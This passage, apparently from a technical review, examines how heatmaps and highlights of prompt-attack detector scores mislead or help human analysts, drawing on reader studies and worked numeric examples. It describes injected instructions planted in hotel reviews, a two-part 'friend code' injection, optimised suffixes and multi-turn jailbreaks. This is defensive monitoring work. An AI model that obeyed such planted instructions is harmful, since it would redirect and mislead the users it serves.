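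The most similar display is in *GLTR* (Gehrmann, Strobelt and Rush, 2019), which helps readers recognise machine-written text. A small language model ranks all possible next words at each position. The tool then colours the actual word green if it ranks in the top 10, yellow if in the top 100, red if in the top 1,000 and purple otherwise. Language models of that time tended to choose likely words, so their text was mostly green and yellow. An optimised suffix would probably appear as a block of red and purple.

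The researchers tested the tool on 35 students from a university course in language processing. Each student judged five texts without colours, had a short tutorial, and judged five more with colours, under a 90-second time limit. Their accuracy rose from 54.2% to 72.3%. The colours may not explain all of this large improvement, because they always came second, after the tutorial and some practice. A group that did both rounds without colours would have shown how much practice contributed. Three of every five texts were machine-written, so a student who always answered "machine" would have scored 60%, more than the students averaged without colours.

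Text from later models was no easier for people to judge unaided. The survey *Machine Generated Text* (2022) cites a review in which untrained readers did no better than chance on text from the 2020 model GPT-3. GLTR's result shows that colours can help when people can't see the relevant property themselves, but the tool depends on how models choose words, and that has changed since 2019.

In *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, Lai and Tan (2018) tested each display on a separate group of 80 crowdworkers. Each participant judged whether 20 hotel reviews were genuine or written by people paid to invent them. A simple classifier labeled 87% of the reviews correctly. The heatmap shaded the ten words with the greatest weight in the classifier, without showing whether each word suggested a genuine or an invented review.

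| What participants saw | Their accuracy |
|---|---|
| The review only | 51.1% |
| The classifier's verdict | 61.9% |
| Verdict and two similar reviews | 69.7% |
| Verdict and heatmap | 72.5% |
| Verdict and a statement that the classifier is about 87% accurate | 74.6% |

A heatmap without a verdict helped only slightly. Adding one to the verdict raised accuracy by 10.6 points, but mostly because participants followed the classifier more often. They agreed with it on 78.7% of the reviews. If they had done so at random, they would have been right about

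$$0.787 \times 0.87 + 0.213 \times 0.13 = 0.712$$

or 71.2% of the time. The heatmap group did only 1.3 points better than that, so there is little sign that the colours helped them recognise the classifier's mistakes. When Lai and Tan highlighted random words instead, participants still followed the verdict on 73.4% of the reviews, significantly more often than with no highlights. Participants in every group would have done better by always accepting the verdict.

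A planted instruction should be easier to check than a fake review. A highlighted sentence instructing an assistant to send readers to a website is itself evidence of an attack, while highlighted words in a hotel review don't show whether the guest stayed there. An analyst can also see that an optimised suffix is garbled. The experiments on fake reviews may therefore underestimate the value of highlights for these attacks. They may be a better guide to jailbreak wrappers, where the highlighted words can be ordinary and the reader has to judge the intention behind them.

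### Do highlights save time?

Calabrese, Neves and colleagues (2024), in *Explainability and Hate Speech*, measured the speed as well as the accuracy of 25 professional moderators from Snapchat. Each moderator judged 800 posts with no explanation, 800 with the policy rule that the post supposedly broke, and 800 with tagged spans. The tags marked, for example, which words named the target and which made a dehumanising comparison. The researchers varied the order of the three conditions and rotated the posts between them.

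Moderators took 18.1 seconds per post on average. The tagged spans saved 1.34 seconds, or 7.4%, while the policy rule made no measurable difference. Accuracy didn't change significantly in either case. Over eight hours of continuous moderation, a 7.4% saving is about 35 minutes.

The policy rule resembles the output of a detector that returns a category, and the tagged spans resemble the output of one that returns positions, so the result favours detectors that return positions. But the tags also explained what was wrong with each span, so the experiment doesn't show whether plain highlighting would have saved as much time.

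The benefit also varied between people. Nine of the 25 moderators became significantly faster with the tags, 13 showed no significant change and three became slower. All three who slowed down had the tagged posts first, when they were still getting used to the material. In a survey afterwards, 84% preferred the tags, and 60% said they had used them consistently.

The explanations were better than a real system would have produced at the time. Calabrese and colleagues took them from human annotations and deliberately included errors, so that 10% of the posts broke no rule and another 10% had a wrong explanation. The best available model for generating such tags had an F1 of 53%. Methods for locating injections score much higher on benchmarks, so explanations this accurate may be more realistic for prompt attacks, at least when the attacks resemble the test data.

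The time saved could also be greater for long documents, because an analyst with a reliable span can skip most of the hotel page, while a moderator reads a short post in full with or without tags. The estimate of 20 seconds instead of six minutes depends on the analyst trusting the location enough to skip the rest.

### Explanations in security work

Results from security operations are less encouraging than those from controlled experiments. In one pilot deployment, cybersecurity analysts made little use of tools that explained an AI system's alerts, and the tools didn't make their decisions more accurate. The developers considered the deployment a failure for incident handling, although another group of security staff was interested in the tools. Analysts in a separate interview study said that explanations could provide valuable insights by highlighting important features, but people may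 expect to benefit from a tool that they wouldn't use under pressure.

*More Questions than Answers?* (Suh, Alperin and colleagues, 2024) also describes difficulties at MIT Lincoln Laboratory in adding explanations to a tool for cybersecurity analysts. This may be partly because explanations of network alerts often consist of technical features and weights, which take effort to interpret. A flagged sentence is easier to interpret, but an analyst still has to open the tool that displays it. Showing the sentence in the alert would remove that step.

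To test this directly, researchers would divide analysts into three groups and give each a mixture of real attacks and false alarms. The first group would see only the detector's verdict, the second would also see the span the detector flagged, and the third would see the verdict and a random span of the same length. The third group is needed because even random highlights made Lai and Tan's participants follow the classifier more often. The researchers should record time, missed attacks and wrongly confirmed alarms separately, since an analyst who accepts every alarm would be fast and miss no attacks but would confirm every false alarm.

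## When does a heatmap of suspicious text mislead its reader?

A heatmap shows a detector's scores only as colours. The software's settings for converting scores to colours can make a harmless prompt look alarming or hide part of an attack that the detector found. Other errors come from what the scores measure or from how people read colours.

### From score to colour

Most heatmaps use one hue and vary its strength. Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022), in *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, set each word's colour saturation equal to its score, so 0 was white and 1 was pure red. A common alternative is to stretch the scores of each prompt over the whole colour range:

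$$c_i = \frac{s_i - \min_j s_j}{\max_j s_j - \min_j s_j}$$

Suppose a user asks whether breakfast is included in the price, and the detector gives no token a score above 0.04.

| Token | Is | breakfast | included | in | the | price | ? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Saturation, stretched | 0% | 100% | 33% | 0% | 0% | 67% | 0% |
| Saturation, fixed scale from 0 to 1 | 1% | 4% | 2% | 1% | 1% | 3% | 1% |

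The stretched scale colours "breakfast" pure red, just as it would colour a token scoring 0.8 in the sentence planted on the hotel page. On the fixed scale, the whole question looks almost white. Stretching gives every prompt a pure red token unless all its scores are equal, so the reddest word doesn't show whether the prompt is an attack.

Stretching the colour scale to fit each prompt's range can also hide an attack. If ordinary text has a surprisal of 3 nats per token and an optimised string has 9, the string is fully saturated red. But if a part number elsewhere in the prompt contains one token at 21 nats, the string's saturation falls to (9 − 3)/(21 − 3), or 33%.

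A scale with the same endpoints for every prompt fixes both problems. In *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations*, Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues (2023) divided all their attribution scores by the largest one in their data, 0.405. This uses the full colour range and keeps colours comparable between sentences, but the heatmap needs a legend to show that full red means 0.405, not 1.

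Surprisal has no natural maximum, so an operator could use clean traffic to set the endpoints of the colour scale. For example, colour might start at the level that 1% of clean tokens exceed and reach full strength at the level that 0.01% exceed. A typical clean page of 2,000 tokens would then have about 20 coloured tokens, and about one page in five would have a fully red token. The system prompt, which Alshaalan and Rodrigues use as the baseline for their detector, is a reference that is easier to obtain. A user's text can't change it, although a very short system prompt provides few tokens for the estimate.

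A fixed scale helps only if the scores are calibrated, meaning that about 80% of the tokens scoring 0.8 belong to an attack. The probes that Doda tested at every token were far from calibrated. On Llama, the scores in harmless XSTest prompts and in missed jailbreaks typically peaked near 1 and ended at about 0.2. In both cases, an analyst would see bright red in the middle and little colour at the end.

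Readers would see this problem immediately if harmless examples appeared beside the suspicious prompt. Hu and colleagues present their heatmaps this way, printing each request once without its attack string and once with it. They also include a harmless sentence about research on automated attacks, and their detector rates this sentence as almost certainly free of any attack string. They didn't test whether these comparisons help readers.

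### Cut-offs and word pieces

Many displays colour only the tokens above a cut-off, which reduces clutter. *DxHF* (2025), a paper on comparing long texts, cites a study by Joshi and Vogel in which limiting the number of highlighted words improved reading performance. But a cut-off at 0.5 makes tokens scoring 0.49 and 0.51 look very different, though their scores are almost equal. A rule that always colours the ten highest-scoring words does worse on clean text, because it highlights ten words even when none are suspicious.

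An adjustable cut-off would let the analyst check whether a span stays coloured at a stricter setting. *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough* (Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) reports that programmers asked for this kind of control. They also strongly preferred shading to exact probabilities, which they found distracting. Marking the setting that flags 10% of benign prompts would help the analyst relate the cut-off to a false-alarm rate.

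Software that colours whole words must also combine the scores of each word's tokens. The result depends heavily on how it combines them, as these invented surprisals show.

| Word | Surprisal of its pieces, in nats | Highest | Mean | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary word in one piece | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Rare surname in four pieces | 12, 2, 1, 1 | 12 | 4 | 16 |

The mean makes the surname paler than the ordinary word, while the other two rules make it much brighter. The sum equals the surprisal of the whole word, but it tends to give higher scores to words with many pieces. It also doesn't work when the scores are probabilities, since four pieces with scores of 0.3 would add up to 1.2. Colouring each piece separately avoids having to choose a rule but can leave a word half red. A good compromise is to colour whole words by one stated rule and show the score of each piece when the analyst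 points at a word.

### Colour in the wrong place

A model that reads from left to right scores each token using only the text before it. Suppose a guest switches from describing the breakfast to describing a chess tournament in the lobby. The first four tokens of the new subject might have surprisals of 9, 7, 5 and 4 nats, and the rest about 3. The heatmap's colour is strongest where the subject changes and fades as the model adapts, even though the later sentences are also about chess.

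An injected instruction on a new subject can leave the same pattern. Its first words are coloured, its later words are pale, and the colour returns at the start of the next innocent review, where the subject changes back. An analyst who deleted only the coloured words would leave most of the instruction in place and remove the start of the next review. Repetition has a similar effect, because a model usually predicts the second copy of a string much better than the first.

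Analysts can guard against being misled by treating coloured words as a place to start reading and checking the full sentences around them. Scores from a model that uses the words both before and after each token, such as LLaDA-Guard, should depend less on where a passage begins, but they may still be high where the text changes subject.

A heatmap of probe scores can colour the text that follows a suspicious instruction. The activations at each token reflect everything before it, so a probe's score may rise only after most of the instruction has passed and stay high into the next sentence. Smoothing the scores with a moving average prolongs the colour further. If the average moves halfway towards each new score and the scores drop from 1 to 0, the first three tokens after the drop still get 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125.

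Running totals cause the largest shift. In the earlier seven-token example of Alshaalan and Rodrigues's detector, the suspicious string begins at token 4, where the total is 1.2, and the total reaches 5.0 at token 7. If ordinary text follows with a standardised entropy of −0.5 per token, the total is still 4.5 at the first ordinary token. A heatmap of the totals would colour this harmless token almost four times as strongly as the first token of the attack, and the colour would take ten tokens to disappear.

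The display can avoid this by marking the estimated start at token 4 and the alarm at token 7 separately, since the detector calculates both. Alshaalan and Rodrigues plot the running total as a line with its threshold and shade the true attack string behind it. A line shows a running total better than colour does, because readers expect a word's colour to describe that word.

### Clean blocks from uncertain scores

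Smoothing removes isolated red words, but it also makes borderline evidence look decisive. The probabilities behind Hu and colleagues' heatmap show how abruptly this can happen. One example is an ordinary prompt that ends with ten surprising tokens, using the default settings and the 50,000-token vocabulary from the earlier example.

| Average surprisal of the ten tokens | Probability for the first token | Probability for the last token |
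|---|---|---|
| 11.6 nats | 0.12 | 0.14 |
| 12.0 nats | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| 12.4 nats | 0.92 | 0.998 |

A difference of 0.8 nats, or about 7%, turns a pale pink block into a nearly solid red one. This happens because the method treats the ten tokens largely as a group, so small differences in each token's evidence add up. The probabilities are correct under the model's assumptions, but those assumptions are rough. A reader also can't see from the block how close it came to having almost no colour.

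One remedy is to show the prompt twice, as Hu and colleagues do, coloured once by the surprisal of each token and once by the smoothed probability. The first version shows which tokens the evidence comes from, and the second shows where the detector puts the boundary. With both, a reader can see that a solid block contains several ordinary words. Showing the result at two smoothing strengths would help in a similar way, because a well-supported block should change little between them.

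### When the attack has no location

Alshaalan and Rodrigues mention jailbreaks that rewrite the request in persuasive language instead of appending a string. A surprisal heatmap may highlight almost nothing in such a prompt, because the text is fluent. Attribution from a guard model may colour the words that name the harmful subject, but these words would also appear in the plain request, and the persuasion is spread over the whole text. Colouring the whole text the same shade would add nothing to a prompt-level verdict. A better display would show the score for the whole prompt and note that the detector found no particular span.

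When an attacker spreads a harmful goal over several turns, a heatmap of the latest message shows only the last part, which may be the most harmless. The display would need a score for every turn and another for the conversation so far. Even that may not be enough, since the cumulative monitor that Pratap and colleagues tested missed most of the successful attacks of this kind.

Some attacks combine parts that are harmless alone. One hotel review might say that the guests' "friend code" is a certain web address, and another, 20 reviews later, might ask that every summary include the friend code. If each review gets a low score by itself, the heatmap leaves both pale. If the detector reacts to the combination, separate patches of colour don't show that the two reviews work together. The software could check whether removing either review stops the alarm and, if so, draw a line between them.

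A heatmap can show even an openly harmful request in pale text. One of the clean examples in the paper by Hu and colleagues asks for a plan to steal from a charity. Their detector correctly flags nothing, because it looks for machine-made strings and nobody appended one. An analyst would be wrong to read this result as "safe", so the legend should read "no machine-made string found" or name whatever else the detector looks for.

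How reassuring a pale text is depends on the kind of attack. If $r$ is the share of attacks that a detector flags and $f$ is its false-positive rate, then the absence of an alarm multiplies the odds of an attack by

$$\frac{1-r}{1-f}$$

For optimised suffixes on Llama 2 7B, the detector of Alshaalan and Rodrigues had a true-positive rate of about 0.85 and a false-positive rate of about 0.22. The absence of an alarm therefore cuts the odds of a suffix to about a fifth (0.15/0.78, or 0.19). If the same detector flagged no jailbreak wrappers, the absence of an alarm would slightly raise the odds of a wrapper, by a factor of 1/0.78, or 1.28.

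Readers may also skip pale text. In *Interface Design to Support Legal Reading and Writing* (2025), legal experts discussed a reading tool that prints important words in black and the rest in shades of grey. Some valued it for getting the gist of a dense text quickly. Others worried about missing context and small decisive expressions such as "at least", or the difference between "must" and "may". An injected instruction can also depend on a short word, so a heatmap should not fade the text it leaves uncoloured.

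### How readers judge the colours

Schuff and colleagues tested whether people understand coloured words as intended. They showed 50 crowdworkers 150 short sentences each, coloured as if to explain a model that judges whether reviews are positive or negative. Participants rated how important one word in each sentence had been to the model, on a scale from 1 to 7. The colours were random, so word length and other features of the text should have made no difference to the ratings.

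Colour had by far the strongest effect on the ratings, as it should. But ratings also rose with word length up to about eight letters, probably because a longer word has a larger coloured area. They were lower in longer sentences and higher for emotionally strong words, and they rose gradually during the session. Schuff and colleagues found the word-length effect again in a study of German sentences and in one that used real attribution scores. The other effects appeared less consistently.

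These biases could matter for prompt attacks. An optimised suffix often consists of short fragments and punctuation, which readers may underrate. One participant rated the importance of a red full stop only 3 out of 7 because they couldn't see why it would matter. A frightening word in a harmless question may seem more important than its colour indicates. But the participants were rating importance, not looking for attacks, so it is unknown how much these biases would affect an analyst's decisions.

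Readers also judge colours relative to each other. In two of the three studies, a word's rating depended on both its colour and how that colour ranked within the sentence. A fixed scale therefore only partly solves the problem with the question about breakfast, since readers may still rescale the colours within each sentence. Some participants treated very faint colour as no colour, so a pale shade is a poor way to show weak suspicion.

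Schuff and colleagues tested two corrections on 60 new participants. Bar charts above the words removed the effect of word length, because every word gets the same drawing area. Adjusting the colours to offset the predicted biases removed the upward drift over the session, but introduced a different distortion by word length. The researchers also expected the bars' visible marks for 0 and 1 to stop readers from judging scores by rank, but they found no such improvement.

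A word's apparent importance also depends on the words beside it. Jacovi and colleagues asked 64 people to rate words in randomly coloured Wikipedia sentences. In a phrase such as "New York", a strongly coloured "New" could make "York" seem more important, while a strongly coloured neighbour from outside the phrase could make it seem less important. In a second experiment, with 36 people and real attribution scores, neighbours again influenced the ratings, but within phrases the influence came from the word on the right. Because the effect differed between the experiments, a simple correction is unlikely to work for every display.

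Jacovi and colleagues question whether explanations should use single words. Colouring whole phrases would remove differences between neighbouring words in a phrase, but, like smoothing, it would hide how much the scores vary.

### When highlights make wrong verdicts convincing

Highlights can mislead even a reader who perceives them correctly. Lai and Tan's study of fake hotel reviews couldn't measure this well, because participants would have done best by always following the classifier. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) used tasks where people and the AI system were about equally good. Participants judged whether beer or book reviews were positive, or answered law school admission test questions. The review tasks used coloured highlights, and the test questions came with written explanations.

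On beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the AI system alone 84%. People who saw the system's verdict and confidence were right 89% of the time. Adding highlights to explain the verdict gave 88%, a difference small enough to be chance, and explanations produced no significant gain in the other two tasks either.

This average combined two opposite effects. For beer reviews and test questions, explaining the verdict raised participants' accuracy when the AI system was right and lowered it when the system was wrong. For book reviews, however, highlights raised accuracy by five points even when the system was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that the system's mistakes on that task were easy to spot, so participants learned to rely on it less.

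The result supports showing a calibrated prompt-level score beside the text. The raw confidence scores in this study were poorly calibrated, so the researchers first corrected them using separate data. In both sets of 50 reviews, the system then made one mistake among the 25 reviews where it was most confident (4%) and seven among the other 25 (28%). Readers can use the confidence score to judge when to be sceptical, but the highlights can look equally persuasive in both groups.

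Another remedy is to highlight the evidence against the verdict as well. Bansal and colleagues did this in a second colour when the system's confidence was below its median. Participants agreed with the system's uncertain verdicts less often, but their overall accuracy didn't improve significantly. In a heatmap of attacks, the second colour could mark words that lowered the detector's score, such as "process" in "How do I kill a Python process?"

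*HoT* (Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues, 2025) found a larger over-reliance effect in text written by language models. The models highlighted the key facts in a question and again in their answer. Sixty-three students then judged whether answers to arithmetic and reading questions were correct, with up to two minutes for each. Some students saw the highlights, and others saw the same answers without them.

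| | With highlights | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per answer | 47 seconds | 62 seconds |
| Correct answers judged correctly | 84.5% | 78.8% |
| Wrong answers judged correctly | 54.8% | 72.2% |

The highlights cut the students' time by a quarter but made them much more likely to accept a wrong answer. The evidence for the harm is stronger than the evidence for the benefit. The loss of 17.4 points is about 2.6 standard errors and the gain of 5.7 points only about 0.9, assuming the two groups were about the same size and the reported spreads are standard deviations between students.

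Whether the highlights help overall depends on how often the answers are right. If $p$ is the share of correct answers, the two groups have equal accuracy when

$$5.7\,p = 17.4\,(1-p)$$

which gives a $p$ of about 0.75. Nguyen and colleagues estimate that highlights still raise accuracy on real datasets, since models answer most of those questions correctly. But alarms about rare attacks can be mostly false. At the precision of 0.11 calculated earlier for Rennervate, the same rates would give an accuracy of 58% with highlights and 73% without. Analysts who see false alarms all day would probably become more sceptical than these students, so the figures are only a warning about the direction of the effect.

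Highlights are also less useful when they mark something other than what the reader needs to find. Vasconcelos and colleagues gave 30 programmers faulty code written by an AI model. Colouring the tokens the model had given the lowest probability helped no more than colouring nothing. A model may give a correct function name a low probability because many other names would also work. Colouring the tokens that programmers were most likely to change led to faster work and more targeted edits.

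A surprisal heatmap has the same weakness, because it shows the analyst which text was hard to predict rather than which text an attacker added. Scores trained on injected spans, like Rennervate's, come closer to showing what was added. But the comparison by Vasconcelos and colleagues probably overstates the benefit of the better highlights, which were based on nine other programmers' edits to the same pieces of code. A trained detector would have no comparable data for a new attack.

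### Deleting the span and comparing two methods

An analyst can test a highlighted span in the same way as a list of high-ranking words, by deleting it, running the detector again and comparing the result with random deletions. The new heatmap should use the same colour scale as the first. With stretched colours, deleting "breakfast" from the harmless question would turn "price" pure red, and the analyst might go on deleting words from a clean prompt. On a fixed scale, the text would stay almost white. If deleting the highlighted words moves the colour to the first remaining words about the chess tournament, the colour was probably marking the change of subject rather than those words.

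Showing two methods side by side helps most when they measure different things. One panel could show surprisal and the other attribution from a guard model, each with its own legend.

| Surprisal | Guard model | Possible explanations | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured | Coloured | Optimised string, or a rare word that triggers the guard | Delete the span and run both again |
| Coloured | Pale | Code, a serial number, another language, or a string the guard doesn't recognise | Compare with harmless text of the same kind |
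| Pale | Coloured | Fluent instruction, harmful request, or a harmless trigger word | Read the sentence and replace the word with a synonym |
| Pale | Pale | Harmless text, or an attack without a location | Check both prompt-level scores and the earlier turns |

When the panels disagree, the analyst can see which explanation to check first. None of the reader studies by Schuff, Jacovi, Bansal, Nguyen and Vasconcelos and their colleagues tested a second run or a side-by-side display of this kind. Both take extra time, so an operator might reserve them for cases where a wrong decision would do serious harm, such as when an agent is about to send money.
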